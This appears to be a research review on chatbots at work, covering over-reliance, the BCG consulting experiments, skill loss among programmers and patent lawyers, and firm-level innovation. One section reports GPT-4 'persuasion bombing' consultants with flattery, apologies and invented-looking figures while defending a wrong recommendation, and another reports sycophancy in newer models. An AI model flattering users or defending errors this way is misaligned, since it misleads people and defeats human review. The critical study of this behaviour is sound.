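### Why fluent text is hard to check

A muddled draft from a colleague gives the reader a reason to look closer. Language models write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones, so the reader doesn't get that clue. At BCG, wrong notes written with GPT-4 tended to score higher for their arguments than correct notes written without it.

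A finished answer also gives the user few chances to notice mistakes along the way. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) distinguishes four stages of mental work that machines can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and specifying the action. Generative AI takes over all four at once. Someone who receives a complete note about which brand to invest in has to go back to the interviews and the spreadsheet to check whether the note reflects them accurately, which uses up much of the time the chatbot saved.

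The same article cautions against simply applying older research on automation to chatbots. One classic finding, the "lumberjack effect", is that the more of the work a machine does, the worse people perform when it fails. Researchers established this with trained operators in limited domains, and it is an open question whether it holds for untrained people who can ask a chatbot about anything.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report in their review of earlier work that explaining an answer can fail to reduce over-reliance and may even increase it, because readers take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. An explanation is probably more useful if it helps readers check the answer faster, for example by pointing to the interview passage that a claim is based on.

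Fluency can also change people's minds when no fact is in dispute. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment with 900 participants in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political topics, and treats this as evidence that fluent conversation suppresses scepticism. But GPT-4 also had personal information about the participants, which may explain the result as much as its fluency does.

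### Less attention with a better tool

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who later led the BCG experiment, studied whether good tools make people careless. His 2022 paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to call for an interview. They had to judge the candidates only on mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua could check because the résumés came from an international survey that had tested people's maths. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect prediction tool, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them how good their tool was. The tool only recommended whether to interview each candidate, and was not a chatbot.

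Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows why a better tool might not lead to better decisions. In the model, a recruiter sees a signal between 0 and 1, and higher values suggest a stronger candidate. The tool's precision is a number *a*, where the signal is pure noise at *a* = 1 and approaches the truth as *a* grows. The recruiter can follow the signal or examine the résumé closely. Close examination always gives the right answer but takes effort *C*, expressed as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. It is worth the effort only if the chance that the signal is misleading is greater than *C*.

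With *C* at 0.2, the recruiter follows the tool whenever it is at least 80% likely to be right. If half of the candidates are strong, the model gives these results for tools with the accuracy of the two imperfect ones in the experiment:

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Recommendations followed unexamined | Errors among those | Errors among all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 10% | 4.0% |
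| 85% | 68% | 6% | 4.1% |

The better tool makes fewer mistakes, but the recruiter examines only 32% of the résumés instead of 60%, so the recruiter saves effort while the firm's decisions are no more accurate. Decisions are perfectly accurate only if the tool is useless and the recruiter examines every résumé, or if the tool is flawless and the recruiter doesn't need to examine any.

In the experiment, recruiters with the better tool spent less time and effort on each résumé than those with the weaker tool and were more likely to follow its recommendations automatically. Dell'Acqua also reports that they were less accurate, but that gap is small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the accuracy of each group from the paper's regression results:

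| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% |

These figures contradict a popular account of the study. Mollick, one of the BCG researchers, writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. According to Collins's figures, they made slightly better ones. Dell'Acqua had also chosen in advance a measure that used the recruiters' confidence, rather than plain accuracy. On that measure, the recruiters with the weaker tool did better, by a margin that only just reached statistical significance.

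The recruiters with the good tool were right 74.4% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They may have accepted its recommendation for one sixth of the résumés and judged the rest as well as recruiters without a tool, who were right 72.3% of the time. Or they may have accepted it for half and been right about only 64% of the rest. Both explanations fit the accuracy figures, but the fall in time and effort points towards the second.

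Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua described the two tools differently to recruiters, saying that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording may have changed their behaviour more than the accuracy figures did. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in recruiters' accuracy, but thinks the difference in time and effort is more likely to recur. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people pay less attention when they trust a tool, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions.

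### What workers report about their own effort

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. The workers described 936 examples from their own jobs and said whether and how they had thought critically in each. The study found that people put less effort into critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task. It also describes a shift in effort from producing material to verifying it, fitting it into the work and overseeing the task.

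The first of these correlations could appear because trust made people careless, but it could also appear because people trusted the chatbot most on tasks it does well, in which case they would be right to check less. Microsoft Research adds that people may review output less critically when they think a task matters little, which is also reasonable if they have judged the stakes correctly. The survey did not test whether the output in the 936 examples contained errors, so it cannot show how often less effort led to a bad result.

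Self-reports can also mislead, because people choose which examples to mention and may remember a quick check as no check at all. At Procter & Gamble, people with a chatbot handed in better proposals but were less likely to expect them to rank highly, so workers can underrate AI-assisted work as well as overrate it.

Software engineers described similarly mixed habits in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026). Most said they would not put a model's code into a working product without human review. But about half said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they frequently used one instead of talking to coworkers. Asking the model first is not over-reliance if the engineer then checks the answer, but an engineer who rarely talks to colleagues has fewer chances to hear that the answer is wrong.

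### How consultants divided the work

Watching what people do is more informative than asking them how hard they think. *Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators*, a December 2025 working paper by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between GPT-4 and 244 BCG consultants working on the case about the clothing company with three brands. The researchers sorted the consultants by whether they or GPT-4 decided what needed doing, and which of the two decided how to do it.

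| Style | Share | What they did | Accuracy | Persuasiveness of the note | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Decided what to do, worked out how in constant dialogue with GPT-4 | Lower than centaurs | High | How to work with AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Decided both, used GPT-4 for selected jobs | Highest | High | More about the subject |
| Self-automators | 27% | Left both to GPT-4 | Lower than centaurs | Lowest | Neither |

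One centaur, for example, asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Cyborgs broke the case into parts, asked GPT-4 to work on each, pointed out contradictions and had it check its answers. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into one or two prompts. According to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 44% of self-automators, or about 12% of all the consultants, submitted GPT-4's text unchanged.

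Self-automators alone could explain the fall in accuracy from 84% without a chatbot to an average of 65% with GPT-4. If all of them had accepted a wrong recommendation, and the other 73% of consultants had done as well as those without a chatbot, only 61% would have chosen the right brand (0.73 × 84%). Some self-automators must therefore have chosen the right brand, or the other consultants must have done better than the control group. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyborgs also made mistakes. When they asked GPT-4 to check its own work, they sometimes found its confident justification of a wrong answer convincing.

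The consultants chose their own style, so the comparison is weak evidence that style affected accuracy. Those who could already see how to solve the case needed GPT-4 less and would probably have been right anyway. Centaurs may have been accurate because they were good at this kind of problem. If so, telling self-automators to work like centaurs would improve their accuracy by much less than the difference between the two groups. There were also only about 34 centaurs, so their accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points.

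Candelon and colleagues, who co-wrote the paper, stress that nobody received different instructions about how to work with AI. That is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which half of the consultants with GPT-4 received an overview of how to write prompts. The overview may have steered some of them towards a particular style.

The findings on learning rest largely on what consultants said and did during one task and in follow-up interviews. People who paste in the whole problem plausibly learn little from it. The experiment did not test skills before and after the task, so it cannot show whether a centaur would do the next case better.

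*Partnering with Generative AI* randomised how 486 people used a chatbot, and the kind of interaction changed the quality and variety of their ideas. This makes it more credible that working style matters, but the task was to find new uses for objects, where nobody can be led to a wrong answer. The equivalent experiment for a business case would randomly assign some consultants to do the core analysis themselves and let others hand it to the chatbot.

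Managers may also have trouble telling the styles apart. Candelon and colleagues point out that a self-automator who accepts the first draft and a cyborg who accepts the tenth look identical in a record of accepted output. They propose tracking the interaction as well as the result, which would mean recording employees' conversations with the chatbot.

### What happened when consultants questioned GPT-4

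A second paper by Randazzo and colleagues, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, examines how GPT-4 replied when consultants challenged its advice on the same kind of case. It classifies the replies by rhetorical tactic and finds that GPT-4's rhetoric escalated. The sample was 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, according to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, from the MIT Sloan School of Management.

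When consultants first asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 mostly added statistics and analysis to support its original recommendation. If they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and shared purpose. It might describe an error as minor, present new precise-looking figures, or say that an objection was correct and then recommend the same brand again. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

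The sample size is unclear. If 72 people had written 4,339 prompts, they would have averaged 60 each, or about two a minute on a task that took consultants with GPT-4 around half an hour. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants, which would mean about 18 prompts each. Both figures could be right if all 244 consultants wrote the prompts and 72 is the number who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. In that case, most consultants never seriously questioned the model, so its replies to criticism could not have misled them.

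Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's article that the "entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." A human in the loop is a person who reviews a system's output before anyone acts on it. The logs support the narrower claim that asking GPT-4 about its own answer was a poor way to check it. They don't show whether a consultant would have rejected the brand if the reply had been shorter or less flattering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of an article on the research, says only that the flood of data "could" lead people to override their own judgement.

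The researchers also designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, which makes every further argument for that answer look like manipulation. If GPT-4 had been right, a reply with more data and the same recommendation would have been what a consultant needed. To show that GPT-4 responded to criticism in a harmful way, the study would have had to compare its replies to objections in this case and in a matching case that it solved. The study also had no group that reviewed GPT-4's advice without going back to the chat, so it cannot show that human review in general fails.

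Downes (2026) raises three other objections. He doubts that the case has a single correct answer, notes that the model dates from 2023, and argues that a model told to "validate" its answer does what people do in that position. The first objection is weak, because 84% of consultants without a chatbot reached the answer the researchers intended. The third is stronger, because a request to validate an answer is ambiguous and a model could reasonably respond with supporting evidence. A consultant who asked for the best case for each of the other two brands might have received a more useful response.

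### Newer models may give way instead

Research on later models has found more of the opposite problem, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with its user too readily. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used knowledge and safety questions to test whether models changed their position over several turns when a user argued for a right or a wrong answer, and found a trend towards sycophancy in newer models. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), from A*STAR, the Singaporean research agency involved in the work, reports that even leading models can give in to persistent misleading arguments.

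The way chatbots are trained may be part of the reason. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn't just make mistakes. It defends them*, cite research by Anthropic in which people sometimes preferred answers that agreed with them to more truthful ones. Training models on such preferences will reward agreement too. Ferrazzi and Smith also cite a Stanford study in which 11 models affirmed users' behaviour in personal matters substantially more often than people did.

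A chatbot can be stubborn and sycophantic at the same time, as GPT-4 was when it flattered the consultants while repeating its advice. Both traits make it harder to check an answer by objecting to it, because the reply is informative only if the model responds differently when it is right and when it is wrong. A model that gives in to every objection is therefore as uninformative as one that never does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 70% of the time. If it keeps 90% of its answers after an objection, whether or not they are right, an answer it keeps is still 70% likely to be right. If it keeps 90% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, an answer it keeps is 84% likely to be right.

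These tests used questions with known answers, and the objections came from the test itself. None repeated the consulting case with a 2026 model and real professionals, so it is unclear which way a current chatbot would err if a consultant questioned its choice of brand.

### Prompts that force reflection

Designers have tried to reduce over-reliance with "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make users think before they continue. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people found the most effective ones frustrating. Participants in that experiment made decisions with a recommendation from an AI system and did not work with long documents.

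Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on longer work in July and August 2025. They recruited 214 people online and gave each five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article and analysing product reviews. Everyone received the same plan and draft for each task, both produced by GPT-4o. In three tasks the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing or unsuitable step, and the draft followed the flawed plan. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through one of four procedures, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted participants as over-reliant on a task if they accepted the flawed draft in their feedback.

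One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second group named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and the control group just clicked "Proceed".

The group that looked for assumptions had the lowest rate of over-reliance and the group with the "what if" question had the highest, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. But neither group differed significantly from the control group in the direct comparisons, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than these results support. Answering both questions also had no clear benefit, although participants rated that version the most helpful.

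A further analysis adjusts for differences between people and tasks. As reported, the assumptions question cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45), but in the raw results the group given that question was the most accurate. The analysis also reports higher accuracy on the flawed drafts, where raw accuracy was lower, and ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse of their raw order. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted inaccurate answers, which were mislabelled as accurate in the text.

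If so, the assumptions question reduced mistakes after all. An odds ratio of 0.45 would lower an error rate of 50% to about 31%. But this reading depends on a correction that Ghosh and colleagues have not made. The experiment also required everyone to use AI and measured only whether they noticed a planted error. It does not show whether employees would still answer such questions carefully after a month.

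### Warnings and outside checks

Warnings have had disappointing results so far. A warning in BCG's overview did not improve accuracy on the business case, and a warning under each answer did not significantly change the creativity of Chinese student teams. Neither result shows how a warning alone affects whether people accept wrong answers, because the overview also taught prompting and the students' task had no wrong answers. A general warning may fail because it tells people that some answers are wrong without telling them which ones.

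Asking the model the same question several times might give a more specific warning. If the answers differ in meaning, the model is probably guessing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a method based on this idea, semantic entropy, which detects many invented answers without an outside source of facts. But a model that repeats a mistake consistently would pass the test, and GPT-4 may well have made the same mistake every time on a case that the researchers designed to mislead it.

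Randazzo and colleagues advise firms to check output outside the chat, for instance against the original documents, but they did not test this advice. The closest evidence is the accuracy of the centaurs, who did calculations and analysis themselves, but they had chosen to work that way. Another approach may be to have people write down their own arguments first. In the health claims experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who did this stayed further from GPT-4's suggestions, though nobody measured whether they made fewer mistakes.

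The same researchers recommend "judge agents", language models that criticise the output of other models. Ferrazzi and Smith similarly argue for having one model write an answer and another review it. This approach is also untested as a remedy for professionals' over-reliance. An earlier experiment found that GPT-4's creative answers improved when a second copy scored them and suggested changes, but making an idea more creative is different from noticing that a recommendation is wrong.

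A critic helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first model. Suppose the first model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and the critic normally spots 70% of errors. If the critic spots errors at its normal rate in those 20 cases, 6 errors remain. If it makes the same mistake as the first model in half of them, 13 remain. Two copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes, and models from different developers may share some because they learn from much of the same text. A critic can also object to correct answers, which takes up staff time and may lead staff to ignore it. A firm could estimate how often the critic misses errors and how often it objects to correct answers by testing it on old cases with known outcomes, just as it can test whether the model is more accurate than its staff.

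## What can workers do once the chatbot is taken away?

Workers need skill to notice a chatbot's mistakes, and they usually gain it by doing the work themselves. If a chatbot does much of that work, they may hand in better reports but learn less from writing them. Most experiments so far have measured what people produced with a chatbot, which does not show what they learned.

To separate a chatbot's immediate help from its effect on learning, researchers randomly give some people a chatbot, then set everyone a new task without one. In an invented example, a new analyst scores 5 out of 10 alone and 7 with a chatbot, then 5 again when it is taken away a month later. The drop from 7 to 5 shows only that the chatbot was useful. But if colleagues who spent the month without a chatbot have improved to 6, using it has reduced the analyst's learning by a point.

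Firms rarely test what workers can do without the chatbot. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use are far better evidence of how people apply their existing skills than of whether they are building new ones. It adds that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Consultants doing data science

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants work that the firm would normally assign to a data scientist. Most of the consultants said they had no coding experience. A randomly chosen group got ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The control group got 20 minutes of training in how to use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources.

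Each consultant then did two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction. BCG's data scientists had developed the tasks with researchers at OpenAI, and made them too hard for GPT-4 to solve without human help. Other data scientists did the same tasks without AI to provide a benchmark.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. As a group they still did worse than the data scientists. Those who already had some coding skills matched the data scientists on coding and statistics but scored well below them on prediction.

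Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT. Those who had used it earlier did no better than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare the chatbot to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes a person stronger only while it is on. They say "upskilling" can mean either being able to do new tasks with a tool's help or knowing enough to do them without it, and the consultants had gained only the first.

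Three hours is little time to learn data science, and the control group had been practising too. The result therefore shows that people who used ChatGPT scored much better without learning detectably more, but it does not show that ChatGPT prevented anyone from learning. The number of participants is also unclear. It is 573 in the abstract and 986 in the introduction, and 487 people handed in work. If many of those who struggled gave up, the scores describe only the more persistent consultants.

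The consultants with ChatGPT also became worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve, because they overestimated it. Successful practice with a chatbot may thus make workers worse at judging what it can do.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, tested people learning something new within their own profession, unlike the consultants, who were trying work outside theirs. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. All of them could use web search and the instructions, and half also had an assistant running on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution.

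The participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to it.

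The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them alone. A firm that wants people to check code written by AI would need them to be good at finding errors.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked:

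| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions on the first task, handed over the second | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

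These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so we can learn almost nothing from the 86%. Those who handed over the work may already have been less interested in Trio. The average across the table is 51%, which puts the group without AI at about two thirds. The seven people who asked only about concepts therefore avoided the loss but had no measurable gain, since they did roughly as well as those without AI in about the same time.

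The participants were freelance or professional programmers who did not need to learn Trio for their jobs. They received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible. Employees who expect to use a tool for years would probably try harder to understand it.

Two further studies point the same way, but less firmly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with optional help, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. But people who find the puzzles hard are likely to ask for more help, which could explain some of the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not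 appear among users linked to the teams of elite contests.

### Patent lawyers after three months

The longest experiment found a similar divide between experienced and inexperienced people. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms for about three months. The claims in a patent application are numbered sentences that set out what only the inventor will be allowed to make or sell, and one careless word can narrow that protection.

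Of the 133 patent lawyers in the trial, a random 90 could use an unreleased writing tool from Google in the experimental tasks and in their daily work. The other 43 got access after the trial ended. According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, the tool rewrote passages on request, gave feedback in a chat and looked for inconsistencies. The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026. During that time, Google updated the tool several times and at one point made Gemini 2.5 Pro its main chat model.

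The lawyers drafted part of a patent application for a fictional invention after 10 days and again after 90. Patent attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers with the tool scored 0.34 SD higher the first time and 0.38 SD higher the second, and those with less than seven years' experience gained more than the rest.

At 90 days the lawyers also had to correct an error-filled application without AI. The newsletter The Signal reports that lawyers who had worked with the tool scored 0.32 SD higher on average, so three months of use had not weakened their judgement overall. But the gain came from the senior lawyers, who scored 0.45 SD higher. Google Research's summary of the trial, *Does better work always mean better workers?*, reports no average gain among the juniors, who had more strong scores but also more weak ones.

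Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He says this is because people need a basic understanding of the work before they can learn from what the tool produces. A senior lawyer can see why a suggested claim is better or worse than their own, while a junior may only see that it reads well.

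The evidence for this difference is weak, because only 24 juniors took the test without AI and only 7 of those were in the control group. If scores varied equally in both groups, the estimate for juniors has a margin of error of about 0.9 SD, so the study could easily have missed a gain as large as the seniors'. By the same rough calculation, the seniors' gain has a margin of error of about 0.5 SD, unless adjusting for differences between lawyers made it more precise.

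The test may also have favoured lawyers who had used the tool because, as Park notes, an AI had generated the faulty application. Lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI-written text may have learned where such text goes wrong, a useful skill but a narrower one than legal judgement.

*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the plan registered before the trial, allowed for up to 350 participants and had them correct sample applications at both the beginning and the end. In the actual trial, 91 lawyers finished, and they did the correction task without AI only at the end. There is therefore no measure of how the two groups compared at this task beforehand, and with so few juniors, random assignment may not have made the groups similar.

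Google ran and funded the study, employs six of the seven researchers and regularly hires the participating law firms. The blind grading limits how much this could have influenced the scores, and the finding that junior staff learned nothing extra does not make the tool look good.

### Having ideas without help

Innovation also depends on whether people can still think of ideas alone. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues tested this in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), using two experiments with 1,100 people recruited online. In the first, 460 people had two minutes each to list unusual uses for three objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. A random third saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another third saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no help. After a one-minute computer game, everyone listed uses for a new object alone.

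Once the chatbot was taken away, people who had seen strategies were less original than those who had worked without help, and their ideas were more alike. People who had seen finished ideas did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure. Neither kind of help had made people more original while they had it, although GPT-4o's own ideas scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than those of the people who saw them.

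The second experiment used puzzles with one right answer, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" ("book"). GPT-4o gave some of the 640 participants the answer and others a list of associated words to guide them. On later puzzles without help, the guided group scored 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had never had help (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had been given answers did about as well as those who had never had help.

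Kumar and colleagues write in their abstract that language models may hinder independent creativity. Their results support this for people who received guidance from the model, but not for people who received direct answers. This seems to contradict the programming study, where people who asked for explanations did better than those who took the code. But those programmers chose to ask and could take their time, whereas Kumar's participants had two minutes to read a list of strategies they had not requested. Kumar and colleagues admit that the extra reading may simply have tired their participants.

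A randomised trial with law students found the opposite effect. In the podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz says that students who used AI early in an assignment did better later without it, though he also warns about using AI to revise legal analysis. Midwest Frontier AI, whose writer commented on a draft of the study, stresses that the trial was short and that harm could still appear with longer use. The AI may have helped students understand the material before they had to reason about it, much as the programmers who asked about concepts kept their skills.

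### Ownership and motivation

People who stop feeling that their work is their own may also put less effort into improving at it. In an experiment published in *Scientific Reports*, Yidan Yin of Penn State and three colleagues studied these feelings among about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. They assigned each person to do a writing task without AI, to work through their own ideas with AI, or to copy and paste an AI's answer (Tkacik, 2026, *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*). Everyone then did a second task without AI.

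After the first task, people who had copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who had written by hand. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do it without AI. People who had worked through their own ideas with AI felt much the same as those who had written by hand. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who wrote down arguments before opening GPT-4 felt more ownership of the result.

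Copying from the chatbot raised people's enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result by up to 29% compared with writing by hand. When the same people had to write the second text themselves, they were 21% less satisfied than people who had written by hand all along, and their confidence and sense of meaning had not recovered.

Yin concludes that relying passively on AI could make employees enjoy their jobs less in the long term. An experiment of 20 to 30 minutes can't show that, because feelings measured a few minutes after copying may be gone by the next day. The researchers also told people to copy, whereas employees who choose to paste in a routine email may never have cared whether it felt like their own. Nobody tested the participants' ability, so their lower confidence doesn't mean they wrote worse.

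In the programming study, some of those who had used the assistant said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid closer attention. On average, the assistant's users thought they had learned less, and they had. This is a hint that workers may notice when they are learning little, even if they find it hard to judge the quality of what they hand in.

### How short the follow-ups are

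Most of these experiments were over within an hour or a few hours:

| Study | Time spent with AI | When the test without AI took place | Compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 3 to 6 minutes | After a one-minute game | Worse after guidance, no clear difference after answers |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Straight afterwards | Worse |
| Wiles and colleagues | Up to 3 hours | At the end of the experiment | No better |
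| Autor and colleagues | About 3 months | At the end of the trial | Better on average, but not for juniors |

Such short tests can overstate the harm, because people who have just lost a tool may do badly for a few minutes due to the interruption. The tests can also miss a slow loss of skill, because somebody who already knows how to do a job will hardly forget it in an afternoon. None of the four studies tested people again after they had worked for weeks without AI.

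### If the chatbot is always there

A manager could reply that none of this matters as long as staff keep the tool. A BCG client pays for a correct analysis, and a consultant who needs ChatGPT to produce one will presumably have it on the next project too. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They left questions about writing code out of their quiz because a chatbot or web search can easily correct syntax errors, and they expect such low-level skill to matter less in future.

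Outages are the most obvious exception, but probably the least important. If a chatbot is unavailable for two days a year, staff can postpone most of the work that needs it. Restrictions on chatbot use can last longer. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that American patent lawyers must protect confidential information when they use AI, so they have to consider how an outside provider stores it. A lawyer whose client forbids such tools has to be able to draft without them.

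The reply also fails when the model makes a mistake that a person has to catch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 10 of 100 analyses. A skilled reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes lets 2 through, and an unskilled one who catches 30% lets 7 through, so the skill prevents 5 mistakes. If a better model makes only 2 mistakes per 100 analyses, the same skill prevents just 1. Better models make the skill less valuable, but whether a firm can do without it depends on how much harm that one mistake would do. A clumsy sentence in a memo does no harm, but a flaw in a patent claim could lose a client its protection.

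Training is the hardest problem, because today's experienced staff mostly built their judgement before chatbots existed. Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, argues that lawyers become competent through years of supervised drafting and research, and that AI now takes over some of this practice. Cline reports no experiment, but the patent trial gives the argument some support, because its seniors had the judgement to learn from the tool. If juniors never acquire that judgement, a firm that saves time on their work now may lack people who can check drafts in ten years. The firm has little reason to prevent this on its own, since a junior it has trained can leave for a competitor.

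Firms could at least find out whether their juniors are learning. Nordqvist suggests having employees explain the reasoning behind a draft, or review a prepared example before they consult the assistant. The patent trial did not test whether either exercise helps people learn, but both would give a firm some idea of what an employee understands. A firm could also have its juniors look for known errors in a document twice a year, without using AI, and compare their progress with that of earlier recruits who took the same test.

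## Do firms innovate more when their staff use chatbots?

Chatbots clearly help people with many individual tasks, but there is little evidence that they lead firms to create more or better products. The best-known paper to report large gains in patents and products turned out to be unreliable. Most other studies of ordinary work don't measure innovation itself, only outcomes such as sales, time spent on email, or the number of papers scientists publish.

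### Why a gain on one task shrinks

In an experiment, everyone in the chatbot group has the tool and a task to use it on. In a firm, the gain also depends on how many people use the tool and for how much of their work. If 40% of a firm's staff use a chatbot regularly, it suits a tenth of what they do, and it makes them 30% more productive at that tenth, the firm's output rises by 1.2% (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3), which few managers would notice in the accounts.

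The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly found that gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not control, than in experiments researchers ran themselves. It also found that traditional companies often changed little about how they organised work, even when individuals became more productive.

Chatbots also do little to shorten some stages of product development, such as laboratory tests, customer trials and regulatory approval. If a product takes 24 months from first idea to launch, and the ideas and written proposal take two of them, halving those two months brings the launch forward by only one month, or about 4%.

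Extra proposals can even slow the later steps. If a committee can fund ten proposals a quarter and chatbots raise the number it receives from 12 to 24, it has twice as much to read and still funds ten. If quality follows a bell curve and the committee picks the ten best, the extra proposals raise the average quality of those it funds from 0.27 to 0.91 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. But if the committee's ratings correlate at only 0.2 with true quality, as in the brainstorming groups that Girotra and colleagues studied, the average rises from 0.05 to 0.18 SD.

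### What staff use chatbots for

AI use at work was still modest in the most recent American surveys cited in *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, 23% of workers used AI for work every week and 9% every day. A 2025 Gallup poll put weekly use at 19% and daily use at 8%. Both surveys include people whose jobs involve little writing or analysis, so use among knowledge workers is probably higher.

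Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked accounts for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations, to the finances of American public companies. They found that adoption was concentrated among larger and more valuable firms that spent more on research and development. A simple comparison of patents between adopters and other firms would therefore attribute to the chatbot a lead that adopters already had. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, but this finding does not make its product look better.

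Counts and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, had a language model sort 175,274 requests that users typed into the chat window of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the company's office programs, during one week in February 2026. Looking things up and revising text accounted for almost 60% of requests. Summarising, meetings, and "ideation and planning" together made up about 7%. The experiments on idea generation therefore concern something that Copilot users rarely ask for.

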